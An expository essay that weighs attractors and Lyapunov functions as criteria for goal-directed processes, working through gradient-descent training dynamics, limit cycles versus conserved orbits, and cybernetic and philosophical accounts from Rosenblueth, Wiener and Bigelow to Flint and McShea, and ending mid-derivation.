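# Lyapunov functions and attractors as criteria for goal-directed processes

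## States, attractors and Lyapunov functions

Several accounts in cybernetics and dynamical systems theory define goal-directedness by the way a process moves, without assuming a mind or intention behind it. On these accounts, a process pursues a goal when it converges to an attractor, which is a set of states that nearby paths approach, or when some quantity, called a Lyapunov function, falls steadily along its path. A marble rolling to rest at the bottom of a bowl fits both descriptions. The training of machine-learning systems fits them less reliably. Some training runs settle, some follow a target that shifts as training proceeds, and some cycle. Whether a training process that cycles counts as pursuing a goal depends largely on the kind of cycling, because the word covers two kinds of motion that respond to a disturbance in opposite ways.

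### Dynamical systems in discrete and continuous time

A dynamical system consists of a set of possible states, called the state space, and a rule that determines how the state changes over time. A state describes the process at one moment in enough detail that the rule determines every later state from it.

In discrete time the rule is a map, x(t+1) = F(x(t)), and applying F repeatedly produces the path. In continuous time the rule is a differential equation, x′ = H(x), where x′ is the rate of change of x. H assigns an arrow to every state, and the path is the curve that follows the arrows. Cessac and Samuelides note in *From Neuron to Neural Networks dynamics* that when H is smooth enough, only one path runs through each state. Different paths therefore never cross, although they can get ever closer to the same set.

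### Training as a dynamical system

Training a model means adjusting its parameters θ, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower a loss L(θ), which measures how badly the model performs. The basic method, gradient descent, repeats the step θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where η is the step size and the gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. This is a dynamical system in discrete time. As the steps shrink, it approaches a continuous one, the gradient flow θ′ = −∇L(θ). *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) compares this flow to a marble sliding down a landscape against so much friction that it never picks up momentum.

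The parameters are often only part of the state. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*, write the state as the parameters paired with whatever else the update uses, such as the optimizer's running averages of past gradients or a store of past experience. Momentum methods, for example, give the parameters a velocity, which can carry them through the lowest point of the loss and up the far side. Someone who watched only the parameters would see the process leave a resting place for no reason, when in fact it still had velocity there and was not at rest.

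Zhang and colleagues leave the data outside the state and call training non-autonomous, meaning that its rule changes with time. Whether training is non-autonomous depends partly on what the state includes. The state can include the data if they depend on what the learner did earlier, and the step count if the step size follows a schedule. But a step count never repeats, so the full state can then neither settle nor cycle, and "converged" can describe only the other components.

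All of this concerns training rather than the trained model. Farid treats training and text generation as different systems that operate on different timescales, and the parameters don't change while a model generates text. A training run that never settles might still yield a model that plays chess well, whenever the engineers stop it, while one that converges might yield a model that only sorts photographs. Farid describes training as a feedback loop that adjusts the parameters "until the output reaches a goal", but if training cycles, the loop may have no such endpoint.

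### The basic terms

| Term | Meaning | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | A state that the rule leaves where it is | A marble at rest in a bowl |
| Invariant set | A set of states that the process never leaves once inside | A fly in a sealed jar |
| Attractor | A set of states that all nearby starting points approach, and that small disturbances do not make the process leave for good | A lake fed by the streams around it |
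| Basin of attraction | All the starting states from which the process approaches a given attractor | The land that drains into the lake |
| Limit cycle | An isolated closed loop of states, which attracts nearby paths unless stated otherwise | A wound grandfather clock, whose pendulum regains its usual swing after a nudge |
| Conserved quantity | A number that stays constant along each path, so that the process never undoes a disturbance which changes it | The energy of a pendulum without friction |
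| Recurrent dynamics | Almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its start, infinitely often, and no smaller set draws it in | Two clock hands whose speeds have an irrational ratio |
| Lyapunov function | A number for each state that falls along every path until the path reaches the attractor | The height of a marble sinking through syrup down the side of a bowl |

"Recurrent" has nothing to do here with recurrent neural networks, whose name refers to their wiring.

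A process can keep moving after it reaches an attractor. The Santa Fe Institute's *attractor* entry lists fixed points, cycles and chaotic sets as examples, and a single training problem with one parameter can show all three. Farid takes the loss L(u) = (u² − 1)²/4, whose graph has two valleys with minima at u = 1 and u = −1. Under gradient flow, every positive start ends at 1 and every negative start at −1, so the two halves of the line are the two basins, and u = 0 is an unstable fixed point on the border between them. Gradient descent also settles at the minima when the step size η is small, but they no longer attract once η passes 1. Changing only the step size then produces other attractors. At η = 1.05 the process ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 1.09, at η = 1.27 it cycles through four values, and near η = 1.6 it becomes chaotic and jumps between the two valleys.

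Mathematicians have not settled on one definition of an attractor. *On the Concept of Attractor* (Milnor, 1985) compares several and proposes one broad enough that every smooth system on a compact (roughly, closed and bounded) state space has at least one attractor. That breadth suits a general theory of long-run behaviour, but it would make having an attractor useless as a test of goal-directedness, because every such system would pass.

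Narrower definitions also need care, because every path trivially "approaches" the whole state space. MathWorld's *Attractor* entry adds that an attractor must not break up into smaller attractors with basins of their own, which rules out counting two valleys as one attractor. This condition still admits the whole space in some systems, such as a disc on which every point circles the centre. Convergence to an attractor is meaningful only if the attractor also draws in states from outside itself.

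An isolated minimum of a loss is usually an attractor of gradient flow. A point on the floor of a flat valley is not, because neighbouring points on the floor are also at rest and so never move toward it, but the valley as a whole may be an attractor. Similar caution therefore applies to the common statement, made for example in *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025), that the minima of a loss, or its flat valleys, are the attractors of gradient flow.

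### A Lyapunov function at work

In the continuous system x′ = −x, x moves toward zero at a rate equal to its distance from zero. Let V = x². By the chain rule, V changes at the rate 2x·x′ = −2x², which is negative everywhere except at x = 0. So V falls along every path that starts away from zero, and x approaches zero from either side. Solving the equation confirms this, since a path that starts at x₀ is at x₀e^(−t) after time t, when V is x₀²e^(−2t). If a disturbance moves x from 0.1 to 3, V jumps from 0.01 to 9 and then starts falling again.

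The method is useful because it requires only the sign of the Lyapunov function's rate of change, not a solution to the equation, which cannot be found for most systems of interest. Cessac and Samuelides point out a familiar example from mechanics, where energy serves as a Lyapunov function in a system that loses energy to friction. Theorems specify what a decreasing quantity proves about where paths end, and under which conditions.

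Under gradient flow the loss is a Lyapunov function, since it changes at the rate −|∇L|², which is never positive. With finite steps, the loss can rise. On the bowl-shaped loss L = λx²/2, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηλ, so V = x² falls at every step when ηλ is between 0 and 2 and rises at every step when ηλ exceeds 2. In the two-valley example at η = 1.05, the loss ends up alternating between about 0.009 and 0.014 and never reaches zero. The loss is therefore not a Lyapunov function for that process, even though the process reliably converges to the two-step cycle. A Lyapunov function for it would have to be some other quantity, such as a suitable measure of distance from the cycle.

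### Attracting cycles and nested orbits

A point moves around the origin of a plane at constant angular speed, and r is its distance from the origin. Two rules for how r changes over time give two kinds of cycling.

Suppose a point circles the origin at one radian per unit of time, and its distance r from the origin follows the rule r′ = r(1 − r²). Then r grows when it is below 1 and shrinks when it is above 1, so the circle r = 1 is an attracting cycle. A point pushed out to r = 1.2 returns to within a millionth of the circle after one turn. The process corrects changes in distance but not in timing, so a point pushed forward along the circle stays ahead of where it would have been.

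Under the rule r′ = 0 the point also moves in a circle, and on r = 1 its motion looks the same as before. But now every radius has its own circular orbit, and these nested orbits fill the plane. A point pushed out to r = 1.2 keeps circling at that radius. The distance r is a conserved quantity, and the motion is the simplest kind of recurrent dynamics. The undamped pendulum is the standard example. Cessac and Samuelides call its resting position a centre, meaning that a point that starts near it stays near it without ever approaching it.

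Lyapunov functions distinguish the two cases. For the attracting cycle, V = (r² − 1)² decreases along every path that starts off the circle, except the one that stays at the exact centre. No continuous function can decrease along nested orbits, because each orbit returns to its starting state, where the function must have its original value. MathWorld attributes the absence of attractors in conservative systems, such as frictionless ones, to their periodic motion. The conclusion is right, but periodicity alone does not explain it, since motion on an attracting cycle is periodic too. Conservative systems have no attractors because they lack contraction, the drawing together of paths that start apart.

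Gradient descent can produce both kinds of cycling. On the plain bowl with ηλ equal to exactly 2, each step turns x into −x, so every starting point other than zero has its own two-step cycle, and a run disturbed from 1 to 1.3 then alternates between 1.3 and −1.3. The two-step cycle in the two-valley problem attracts nearby runs, and at η = 1.05 a small disturbance shrinks to roughly 60 per cent of its size every two steps. To tell which kind of cycle a run is on, one has to disturb it and see whether it returns to the same cycle, because an undisturbed run repeats in either case.

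Researchers disturb training runs, but they tend to measure something other than the state. Zhang and colleagues count a run as stable if its performance returns to the earlier level within a bounded time. On a simulated running task, one brief spike in the step size caused a lasting collapse in training with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, while two others, SAC and TD3, kept learning. Recovery of performance is weaker evidence than recovery of the state. For example, in a model with two weights, a and b, and the loss (ab − 1)²/2, gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant. Farid cites a general proof that symmetries of a network produce such conserved quantities, which finite steps break. If a disturbance moves the weights from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1), the flow brings the loss back to zero, but at about (1.34, 0.74). A performance test would show a full recovery, although the process never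 returns to its earlier state.

### Fixed losses, moving targets and opposed learners

Whether training settles depends a good deal on where its loss comes from. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) sets out the textbook case, in which the loss is the average error over a fixed set of examples and so remains the same function of the parameters throughout training. Computing each step from a few random examples makes the steps noisy but does not change this function. With a moving target, the training signal changes during training because it depends on the learner's own estimates or on another learner. For example, a program that learns to judge positions in a game may correct its score for one position using its own score for the next, so every correction changes the standard for later ones. When two learners train against each other, as when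 one network forges images and another tries to detect the forgeries, each has a loss that depends on the parameters of both. The state of the process is the pair of parameter lists, and an improvement for one side can be a setback for the other, so there may be no single function that the pair descends. In the simplest contest of this kind, one side adjusts x to lower the product xy while the other adjusts y to raise it, and in continuous time the pair moves around one of a set of nested circles.

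## Accounts that identify a goal with an attractor

The oldest of these accounts relies on feedback rather than attractors. The physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published it in 1943 as *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a founding paper of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Later writers kept the idea that a goal-directed process compensates for disturbances but gradually dropped the requirements on its mechanism, which changed which cycling processes count as goal-directed.

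### Purpose as negative feedback

In 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour purposeful when an observer can interpret it as directed at a final condition, meaning some definite relation to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo fits this definition, and its final condition is contact with the target. A clock does not fit it, because its movement, though orderly and designed for a purpose, leads to no final condition. The pendulum of a wound clock follows a limit cycle, so their definition excludes a process that most attractor accounts count as goal-directed.

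They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under negative feedback, in which a system registers how far it is from the goal and acts to reduce the difference. A snake that strikes at a frog may get no more information about the frog's position once it begins to strike, so the strike is purposeful but not teleological. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, explain how feedback answers the old objection that a goal lies in the future and so cannot affect the present. Their example is a heat-seeking missile, which keeps comparing its position with that of the heat source and adjusts its course to reduce the difference. The cause of each adjustment is the present difference rather than the future impact, which may never happen.

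This kind of control also works when the target moves. Suppose a target travels along a line at speed v, and a pursuer's velocity is always k times the gap between them. The gap settles at v/k, so with v = 1 and k = 10 the pursuer trails the target by 0.1. The pursuer never catches the target and its position never converges, but the gap returns to v/k after a disturbance. The process therefore has an attractor if its state is defined as the gap, but not if it is defined as the pursuer's position.

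Negative feedback doesn't guarantee that errors shrink. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) describes a patient with cerebellar damage who tries to drink from a glass of water, and whose hand swings wider and wider until the water spills. Gradient descent on a bowl-shaped function similarly overshoots the minimum by more at each step when the step size is too large.

Errors can also persist without growing. Busseniers and colleagues give predators and prey as a natural case of negative feedback, since more predators leave fewer prey, which support fewer predators. In the simplest model of this, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s, the number of prey x and the number of predators y follow x′ = x − xy and y′ = xy − y, in suitable units. The quantity x + y − ln x − ln y stays constant along every path, so the populations circulate on nested loops. If a hunter shoots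 some of the predators, the populations generally move to a different loop, and the feedback never returns them to the old one. A feedback account of goal pursuit must therefore also require that the corrections bring the process back.

### Plasticity and persistence

Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) replaced the feedback loop with a relation he called directive correlation. For example, an aircraft's position at one moment influences both where the aircraft will be a few seconds later and, through the aiming equipment, where an anti-aircraft gun points. If the aircraft had been somewhere else, the gun would have pointed somewhere else too, and the shell would still have hit. In general, a response and a circumstance are directively correlated with respect to a later event when some earlier variable influences both and, over a range of values of that variable, they always match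 in the way needed to produce the event.

Sommerhoff's goal is an event at a particular time, and nothing has to return to it or stay there afterwards. The gun matches its response to the circumstances in advance instead of correcting an error after it occurs. Busseniers and colleagues treat this as an advantage of feedforward control, since negative feedback can act only once a disturbance has had some effect.

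The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite made plasticity central in *Scientific Explanation* (1953). He called a system's behaviour plastic if, from a given initial state, it would reach the goal under more than one set of external conditions. A rat's behaviour is plastic in this sense if it takes the left passage to its food when the right one is blocked, and the right one when the left is blocked. Two sets of conditions are enough, so the criterion is easy to meet unless one also considers how many sets there are and how much they differ.

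In *The Structure of Science* (1961) and in lectures published in 1977, Ernest Nagel concentrated on compensation. He considered a system with several parts and some property G, such as a human body whose temperature stays within a normal range. A change in one part, such as an increase in heat loss through the skin, would by itself make the system lose G. If the other parts then change so that the system keeps or regains G, it is directively organized with respect to G. Nagel also required that the parts could vary independently at any moment, so that the compensation is a fact about how the system works and not a consequence of how its parts are defined. He called the maintenance of goal-directed behaviour through such compensating changes "persistence".

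In a deterministic system, plasticity (reaching the goal from different starting states) nearly coincides with persistence (reaching it despite disturbances). The system's rule determines what happens next from the current state alone, so a process that has been pushed into some state continues exactly as if it had started there. Both properties therefore depend on the extent of the basin of attraction. This equivalence fails when a disturbance changes the rule itself.

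### Heylighen's far-from-equilibrium attractor

The biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy had reached a similar idea by studying open systems, which exchange matter and energy with their surroundings. He emphasised their equifinality, the tendency to reach the same final state from different initial ones. According to *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"*, he accepted that cybernetic and open systems both counteract outside disturbances, but held that they do so through different causes. One of the kinds of finality he distinguished covers any process that a formula can describe as if its present behaviour depended on its final state. A cup of coffee cooling to room temperature fits this description, though nothing in the cup regulates the coffee's temperature.

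Heylighen (2023), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, defines a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor of a dynamical system. He argues that this definition explains the features by which earlier writers had recognised goal-directedness, including equifinality, plasticity, persistence and concerted action, in which the parts of a system change together in ways that lead to the same end.

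All four properties follow from the attractor in a system where two quantities, x and y, both change at the rate 1 − x − y. Their sum approaches 1 from any start, so the line x + y = 1 is an attractor. The system goes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and from (0.8, 0) to (0.9, 0.1), reaching the same sum from different starts (equifinality) and by different routes (plasticity). If a disturbance then raises x from 0.5 to 0.9 while y is at 0.5, the sum returns to 1 (persistence) because x and y each fall by 0.2, even though the disturbance affected only x (concerted action). The system comes to rest at (0.7, 0.3), so the disturbance permanently changes the difference between x and y.

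Energy doesn't appear in the derivation. Heylighen adds "far from equilibrium" as a separate condition, which requires a continuing supply of energy to reach and maintain the goal, to exclude cases such as a ball that returns to the bottom of a bowl. Living things easily meet this condition, and *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) remarks that the only true equilibrium state for a living organism is death.

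Heylighen's definition isn't limited to point attractors. His 1998 entry *Attractors*, in the online cybernetics encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica Web, includes the swing of a spring-powered clock pendulum and chaotic attractors among its examples. If "attractor" has the same meaning in the 2023 definition, then a cycle that needs a supply of energy can be a goal, and the clock that Rosenblueth and his co-authors excluded counts as goal-directed. The clock doesn't have to measure its distance from the cycle, as long as disturbances of its swing die away.

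For Busseniers and colleagues, including Heylighen, equifinality need not refer to an end state. A goal can be a stable pattern in time, such as remaining in a certain part of the state space while the system keeps changing. They add that a goal generally reduces entropy, making some states more probable than before. Without this condition, a frictionless pendulum would also qualify, because it remains in a limited part of its state space. Points scattered over a disc stay just as scattered when the disc rotates, but under the rule r′ = r(1 − r²) they collect on the circle r = 1. The entropy condition therefore favours this attracting cycle over the nested orbits of the rotating disc.

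*What does it mean to be an agent?* (2023) instead defines goal-directed processes as those conducive to stable end states and their maintenance, and identifies the goal with the end state itself. A cycling process fits this definition only if "state" can mean a lasting pattern of activity, in which case the disagreement with Busseniers and colleagues is largely about terminology.

### What a disturbed process has to restore

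The example with x and y leaves open how much of a system must return after a disturbance. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) studies this in Lenia, a grid simulation in which each cell's value changes according to the values around it. Some patterns in Lenia hold their shape while they travel across the grid. For four such patterns, the researchers hid a three-by-three block of cells at each position in the pattern's body, so that the update rule could no longer use those cells.

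The patterns differed greatly in how much they could withstand. One died when the hidden block lay almost anywhere along its front. Another never died, although some blocks made it grow without limit or turn into something else. Many disturbed patterns regained their usual shape but moved in a new direction. Large changes of direction occurred only after long recoveries with severe distortion. In a separate test with larger hidden regions, three of the four patterns tended to turn away from those regions, although nobody had designed them to.

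Cool and colleagues call this partial equifinality. Each pattern is an attractor that contains many positions and headings, and the dynamics restore its shape but not its heading. Their measure of recovery compares the sorted values of the active cells, so it ignores position and heading by design. Similarly, the attracting cycle in a plane restores the radius but not the timing, and gradient flow in the network with two weights restores the product ab but not a² − b². In each case, the attractor account can count as the goal at most what the process restores, which may be much less than its full state.

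The Center Leo Apostel (CLEA) in Brussels, where Heylighen and Busseniers worked on the origins of goal-directedness, has set two standards for how well a system must recover from disturbances to count as goal-directed. Both apply to organizations, which CLEA defines as networks of reactions that produce everything they consume and nothing outside the network. *The Origins of Goal-directedness* treats all organizations as directed at maintaining themselves from the moment they exist. *A Research Story* counts only resilient organizations, which also maintain themselves when disturbed. It excludes convection cells, the circular currents in a liquid heated from below, because a small drop in the temperature difference may destroy them.

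In the convection example, stirring the liquid changes the system's state. The currents are an attractor, so they can form again if the heating stays the same. Reducing the heating changes the system's rule and can remove the attractor. CLEA's stricter condition therefore requires an attractor that also survives changes in the conditions that produce it. In training, a larger step size can likewise stop a minimum from being an attractor, as it does in the loss with two valleys.

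*A Research Story* is more lenient than the usual attractor account in another respect. An organization may count as resilient even if a disturbance turns it into a new one with a different structure. In attractor terms, it has moved from one basin to another, which normally counts as a failure to recover.

Whether a system counts as goal-directed can depend on the level of description, as a small network that Busseniers and colleagues use for illustration shows. Substance a turns into b, b turns into c, and c turns back into b. Suppose that each reaction proceeds at a rate equal to the amount of its input, and that there is one unit of each substance at the start. Then a disappears, and b and c settle at 1.5 units each. Adding a unit of either a or b raises the total amount, which the reactions conserve, so b and c then settle at 2 units each, and any added a disappears. The network therefore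 returns to its earlier state if that state is described by which substances are present, but not if it is described by their amounts.

### Optimizing systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint reaches a similar definition from computer science. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve toward a small set of target configurations from any point in a larger basin of attraction, and continues to do so despite disturbances. He treats the whole physical system as one, without first separating an agent from the thing it acts on. A construction crew with its materials and plans is an example, because if someone removes a wall during the night, the crew rebuilds it.

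Another example is a program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent on the function (x² − 2)², with a step size of 0.001. If someone overwrites the current estimate while the program is running, later steps bring it back. Near the answer, each step removes about 1.6 per cent of the remaining error. The basin is smaller than the one Flint gives, which is every number that the variable can hold. An estimate of −1 leads to the negative square root, an estimate of exactly 0 does not change because the slope there is zero, and from an estimate of 30, the steps overshoot by increasing amounts. The program still fits Flint's definition.

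Flint uses a satellite as an example of a system without this tendency, because it doesn't move back toward its old orbit after a small change in its trajectory. This fits the distinction between the two kinds of cycling, since a small disturbance puts an ideal satellite into a neighbouring orbit. An attracting cycle meets his definition if the target set contains all the states on the cycle. The definition requires the set to be small compared with the basin, but it doesn't require the process to stop once it gets there.

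Flint writes that his optimizing systems are already known in dynamical systems theory as systems with one or more attractors. He adds ways to compare them. Robustness is how far, and along how many dimensions, one can disturb a system before it stops heading for its target. Duality is the extent to which one can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part that it optimizes. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change gives it a different target, as when someone edits a few memory registers in a robot that moves a vase.

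These measures distinguish systems that the word "attractor" groups together. A ball rolling into a valley cannot get past a barrier, whereas a robot that keeps putting the ball at the bottom can lift it over. But if the state includes the robot's memory, high retargetability means that a tiny change to the right registers moves the whole system into another basin. The robot is robust to changes in the position of the object it moves but fragile to changes in its own memory, so how firmly it holds its goal depends on which of these is disturbed.

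The renaming charge often comes with a second objection, that the account leaves out agency. Flint does this deliberately. He counts a tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent, and treats agents as a subset of optimizing systems. *A Matter of Time* (2026) makes the general point behind the objection, which is that a system may compensate by returning to an attractor that supports its survival without having any internal organization that anticipates the future. On that view, goal-directedness belongs to an autonomous organization that maintains the conditions it needs to continue, and a machine that reaches a target set by its designer lacks something important. The objection is sound if "goal-directed" is meant as "agentic", but it has less force against the narrower claim that convergence captures one feature that agents share with trees and square-root programs.

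### Goals that last and goals that lapse

The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield proposes the strictest condition in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2012). He groups the possible states of a system into macro-states and assigns each individual in a population one of these as its goal. The goal may depend on the past of the individual and of its environment. In every round, each individual that has not reached its goal moves to a random macro-state. Once an individual reaches its goal, it stays there forever and the goal stops changing. Butterfield takes these requirements to express the idea that a goal state is an attractor.

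If there are 100 macro-states and each is equally likely in every draw, an individual has a 1 per cent chance of hitting its goal in any round, even if the goal has just moved. After 459 rounds, the chance that it is still searching falls below 1 per cent. The individual thus reaches its goals reliably without gradually approaching them, since a near miss doesn't improve its chances on the next draw. Butterfield concedes that this random search doesn't deserve the names control, feedback or learning, and says one could add rules that reduce the difference from the goal. His concession shows that "never left once entered" restricts what happens after arrival but not how the process arrives. Since Butterfield's individuals can't be knocked out of their goals, the condition doesn't test recovery either.

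A macro-state can contain many detailed states, so a process could cycle among them forever without leaving its goal. The strict condition rules out processes that enter the goal and leave again, as noisy processes usually do. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* notes that such systems generally have no strict attractors, because outside events can always push them out. For a region A, it instead uses the probability of entering A minus the probability of leaving it. This works best if the first probability applies to systems outside A and the second to systems inside, because entries and exits are equally frequent overall in a steady state and the difference would otherwise be zero. For instance, if a system has a 20 per cent chance of entering A at each step when outside it and a 1 per cent chance of leaving when inside, it spends about 95 per cent of its time in A.

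Many ordinary goals end when someone achieves them, as when a person reaching for a cup stops once they have hold of it. Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, allow for this by treating goals as transient attractors in a changing field of perception and movement. While a goal is active, the organism compensates for disturbances to its pursuit, but the goal can end when the organism achieves it or gives it up. They connect such goals to the organism's self-maintenance through networks of means and ends.

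A transient attractor is not an attractor of the complete system. Suppose the hand's distance from the cup shrinks steadily while a switch is on, and the switch turns off when the hand arrives. While the switch is on, contact with the cup is an attractor for the hand's motion. But in the complete system, which includes the switch, the process only passes through the state where the hand touches the cup and the switch is on. Barandiaran and Rama's account therefore requires holding some slowly changing part of the system fixed and asking where the rest would go. The same method suits a learner whose target changes during training. The current update rule may have an attractor at each moment, even if the target moves before the learner reaches it and the full process never settles.

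### Direction from an enclosing field

The biologist Daniel McShea holds that the sources of an entity's goal-directed behaviour are spatial fields external to it (*Agency as Internal Control*, 2024). A typical case is a bacterium that swims toward sugar. The sugar spreads through a region much larger than the bacterium, so if the bacterium strays, it is still inside the field and can turn back. This accounts for persistence. The field also accounts for plasticity, because it reaches many starting positions. Babcock and McShea argue in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (2023) that this form of teleology is compatible with physical determinism, since the field acts on the entity in the present.

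A field in this sense resembles the arrows that a differential equation assigns to states, but McShea's fields surround the entity in physical space, whereas the arrows belong to an abstract state space that can include the entity's own internal condition. A loss landscape is a field only by analogy, because a learner's parameters don't travel through a physical region that contains the loss. If the analogy is acceptable, the data and the loss direct the parameters from outside. Otherwise, a field must be literally spatial, and gradient descent falls outside the account even when it converges perfectly.

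Being inside a field also doesn't guarantee convergence. A cork carried by a whirlpool may simply circle, so the account needs plasticity and persistence as tests of behaviour. McShea can answer the complaint about agency, since *Agency as Internal Control* relates agency to the layers of fields inside the agent. The bacterium's direction comes mostly from the sugar around it, while an animal with many nested levels of internal control directs more of its own behaviour.

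Whether a process that keeps moving counts as goal-directed under these accounts depends on whether the end must be a single point, whether the process must reach it, and whether the process must correct disturbances.

| Account | Must the end be a point? | Must the process reach it? | Must it correct disturbances? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow | No, but it must be a final condition, which a clock lacks | No, it must only be directed at it | Yes, through feedback, if the behaviour is to be teleological |
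| Sommerhoff | No, the end is a later event | Yes, over a range of circumstances | Not afterwards; the response matches the circumstances in advance |
| Braithwaite | No | Yes, under more than one set of conditions | Only in the sense that it succeeds under different conditions |
| Nagel | No, many states can share the property G | It must have G or regain it | Yes, through changes in other parts |
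| Heylighen | No, if his 1998 use of "attractor" applies | It must approach the attractor | Yes, within the basin |
| Busseniers and colleagues | No, a stable pattern in time is enough | There need be no end state to reach | Yes, under varied circumstances |
| Flint | No, a small target set is enough | It must tend toward the set | Yes, along at least some dimensions |
| Butterfield | No, a macro-state can contain many states | Yes, and it must stay forever | The model includes no disturbances after arrival |
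| Barandiaran and Rama | No | No, the organism may abandon the goal | Yes, while the goal is active |
| Babcock and McShea | No, a field supplies the direction | No | Yes, while the entity remains in the field |

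## What the existence of a Lyapunov function shows

Under mild conditions, every stable attractor has a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls as the process runs, so the two criteria pick out the same processes. The function can seem to reveal more about a process because it gives every state a value, and those values can be read as a ranking of states with the goal at the bottom, whereas an attractor identifies only where the process ends up.

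### The converse theorems

A quantity can fall forever without the process converging to anything. If x′ = 1, the quantity e^(−x) keeps falling but stays above zero, while x grows without limit. Aleksandr Lyapunov's theorem from the 1890s therefore places conditions on the function's shape as well as its direction of change. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) gives the modern version for a rule that does not change with time. If a function V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and at each distance from the target it falls at no less than some positive rate, then the target is asymptotically stable, meaning that paths starting close to it stay close and eventually converge to it.

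Converse theorems run the other way, from stability to the existence of a function. José Luis Massera proved the first one for asymptotic stability in 1949. His method is to follow the path from a state x through its whole future, convert its distance from the target at each moment into a number, and add up the results:

V(x) = ∫₀^∞ α(|x(t)|) dt

Here α is an increasing function that makes the total finite. V falls as the process moves on because the total no longer includes the stretch of path already covered. For x′ = −x and α(s) = s², a path starting at x₀ gives ∫₀^∞ x₀²e^(−2t) dt = x₀²/2, half the familiar function x².

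In 1955, Jaroslav Kurzweil and Massera submitted stronger results within two months of each other, showing that the function can be infinitely smooth even if the rule is only continuous. Later mathematicians extended the theorems from fixed points to closed sets of states, including cycles.

Requiring a Lyapunov function still excludes a few processes that converge. Suppose a point moves around a circle according to θ′ = 1 − cos θ. It rests at θ = 0 and moves forward everywhere else, so it approaches the resting point from every start. But a nudge forward to θ = 0.1 sends it all the way round, and it takes about 20 units of time just to reach the far side. No continuous function can decrease all along this path. Just past θ = 0, its value would be almost the same as at rest, so it could not decrease all the way round and still end at the resting value. A process with a Lyapunov function must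 therefore return to its resting point, and small disturbances must have only small effects on it.

When a system's rule changes with time, how long it takes to recover can depend on when it is disturbed. If x′ = −x/(1 + t), then x converges to zero, but a disturbance at time 0 takes 1 unit of time to halve, whereas one at time 99 takes 100. Training with a shrinking step size can behave this way. The quantity x² falls throughout, but for a given x it falls more slowly as t grows, so it does not meet the conditions of Lyapunov's theorem. Kellett credits I. G. Malkin with recognising that those conditions guarantee uniform convergence, in which the time to recover does not depend on when the disturbance happens.

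Kellett also describes theorems showing that a smooth Lyapunov function exists exactly when the stability is robust, meaning that it survives some small alteration of the rule at every state outside the attractor. For a continuous rule and a compact attractor, asymptotic stability is always robust in this sense, so the function's existence gives no further information. If the rule has jumps, asymptotic stability may not be robust. This robustness is much weaker than CLEA's requirement that an organization survive changes in the conditions that produce it, because the alteration may have to be extremely small and may shrink to nothing near the attractor.

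### Many functions for one process

Even if every stable attractor has a Lyapunov function, the function does not show how the process ranks the states outside the attractor, because each process has many such functions and they rank those states differently.

Suppose x′ = −x and y′ = −2y, so x and y both approach zero. The quantity x² + y² changes at the rate −2x² − 4y², and x² + 100y² changes at the rate −2x² − 400y². Both quantities decrease everywhere except at the origin. The first is 1 at (1, 0) and 0.25 at (0, 0.5), so by that measure (0, 0.5) is nearer the goal. The second is 1 at (1, 0) and 25 at (0, 0.5), so by that measure (1, 0) is nearer.

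Different Lyapunov functions for this process can order the same states differently. Economists accept that many utility functions represent the same preferences, but only if they all order the options the same way. Every Lyapunov function for this process is lowest at the origin and decreases along each path. For example, the path from (1, 1) passes through (0.5, 0.25), so every one of them places (0.5, 0.25) below (1, 1). No path connects (1, 0) with (0, 0.5), and the dynamics don't determine which is lower. A preference would have to rank such states, because it determines how much of one shortfall is as bad as a given amount of another.

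Lyapunov proved that if a linear system is asymptotically stable, one can choose any positive quadratic rate of fall and find a quadratic function that falls at exactly that rate. In the example, the function ax²/2 + by²/4 falls at the rate ax² + by² for any positive a and b. For nonlinear systems, *Computation of Lyapunov functions for nonlinear differential equations via a Massera-type construction* (2016) gives a method for constructing Lyapunov functions. Under the paper's assumptions, the method can start from any norm (a measure of distance from the origin) and from a wide range of increasing functions of that distance.

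The speed at which a Lyapunov function falls is equally uninformative by itself. Kellett points out that a suitable rescaling can make any Lyapunov function fall exponentially, even when the process does not converge exponentially. For example, if x′ = −x³ and x starts at 1, x is still about 0.1 after 50 units of time. Yet the function that equals e^(−1/(2x²)) away from zero, and 0 at zero, shrinks by a factor of e in every unit of time. Someone who used this function's rate of fall to measure the strength of goal pursuit would get the same value for a process nearly at a standstill as for one that converges quickly.

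### Why an attracting cycle passes

The target of a Lyapunov function can be a whole cycle instead of a point, though several textbooks appear to rule out Lyapunov functions for cycling processes. *A puzzle on the existence of Lyapunov functions for Limit cycle system* (Gan, Wang and Ao, 2019) cites Steven Strogatz for the view that a system with a Lyapunov function has no closed orbits, and Hirsch, Smale and Devaney for a similar statement about strict Lyapunov functions in the plane. Both statements concern functions that fall everywhere except at fixed points. No function can do that on a closed orbit, for the same reason as on the nested orbits.

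The attracting cycle with r′ = r(1 − r²) and constant rotation is an example. Let V = (1 − r²)²/4, a quarter of the earlier function (r² − 1)². By the chain rule, V changes at the rate

−r(1 − r²) · r′ = −r²(1 − r²)²

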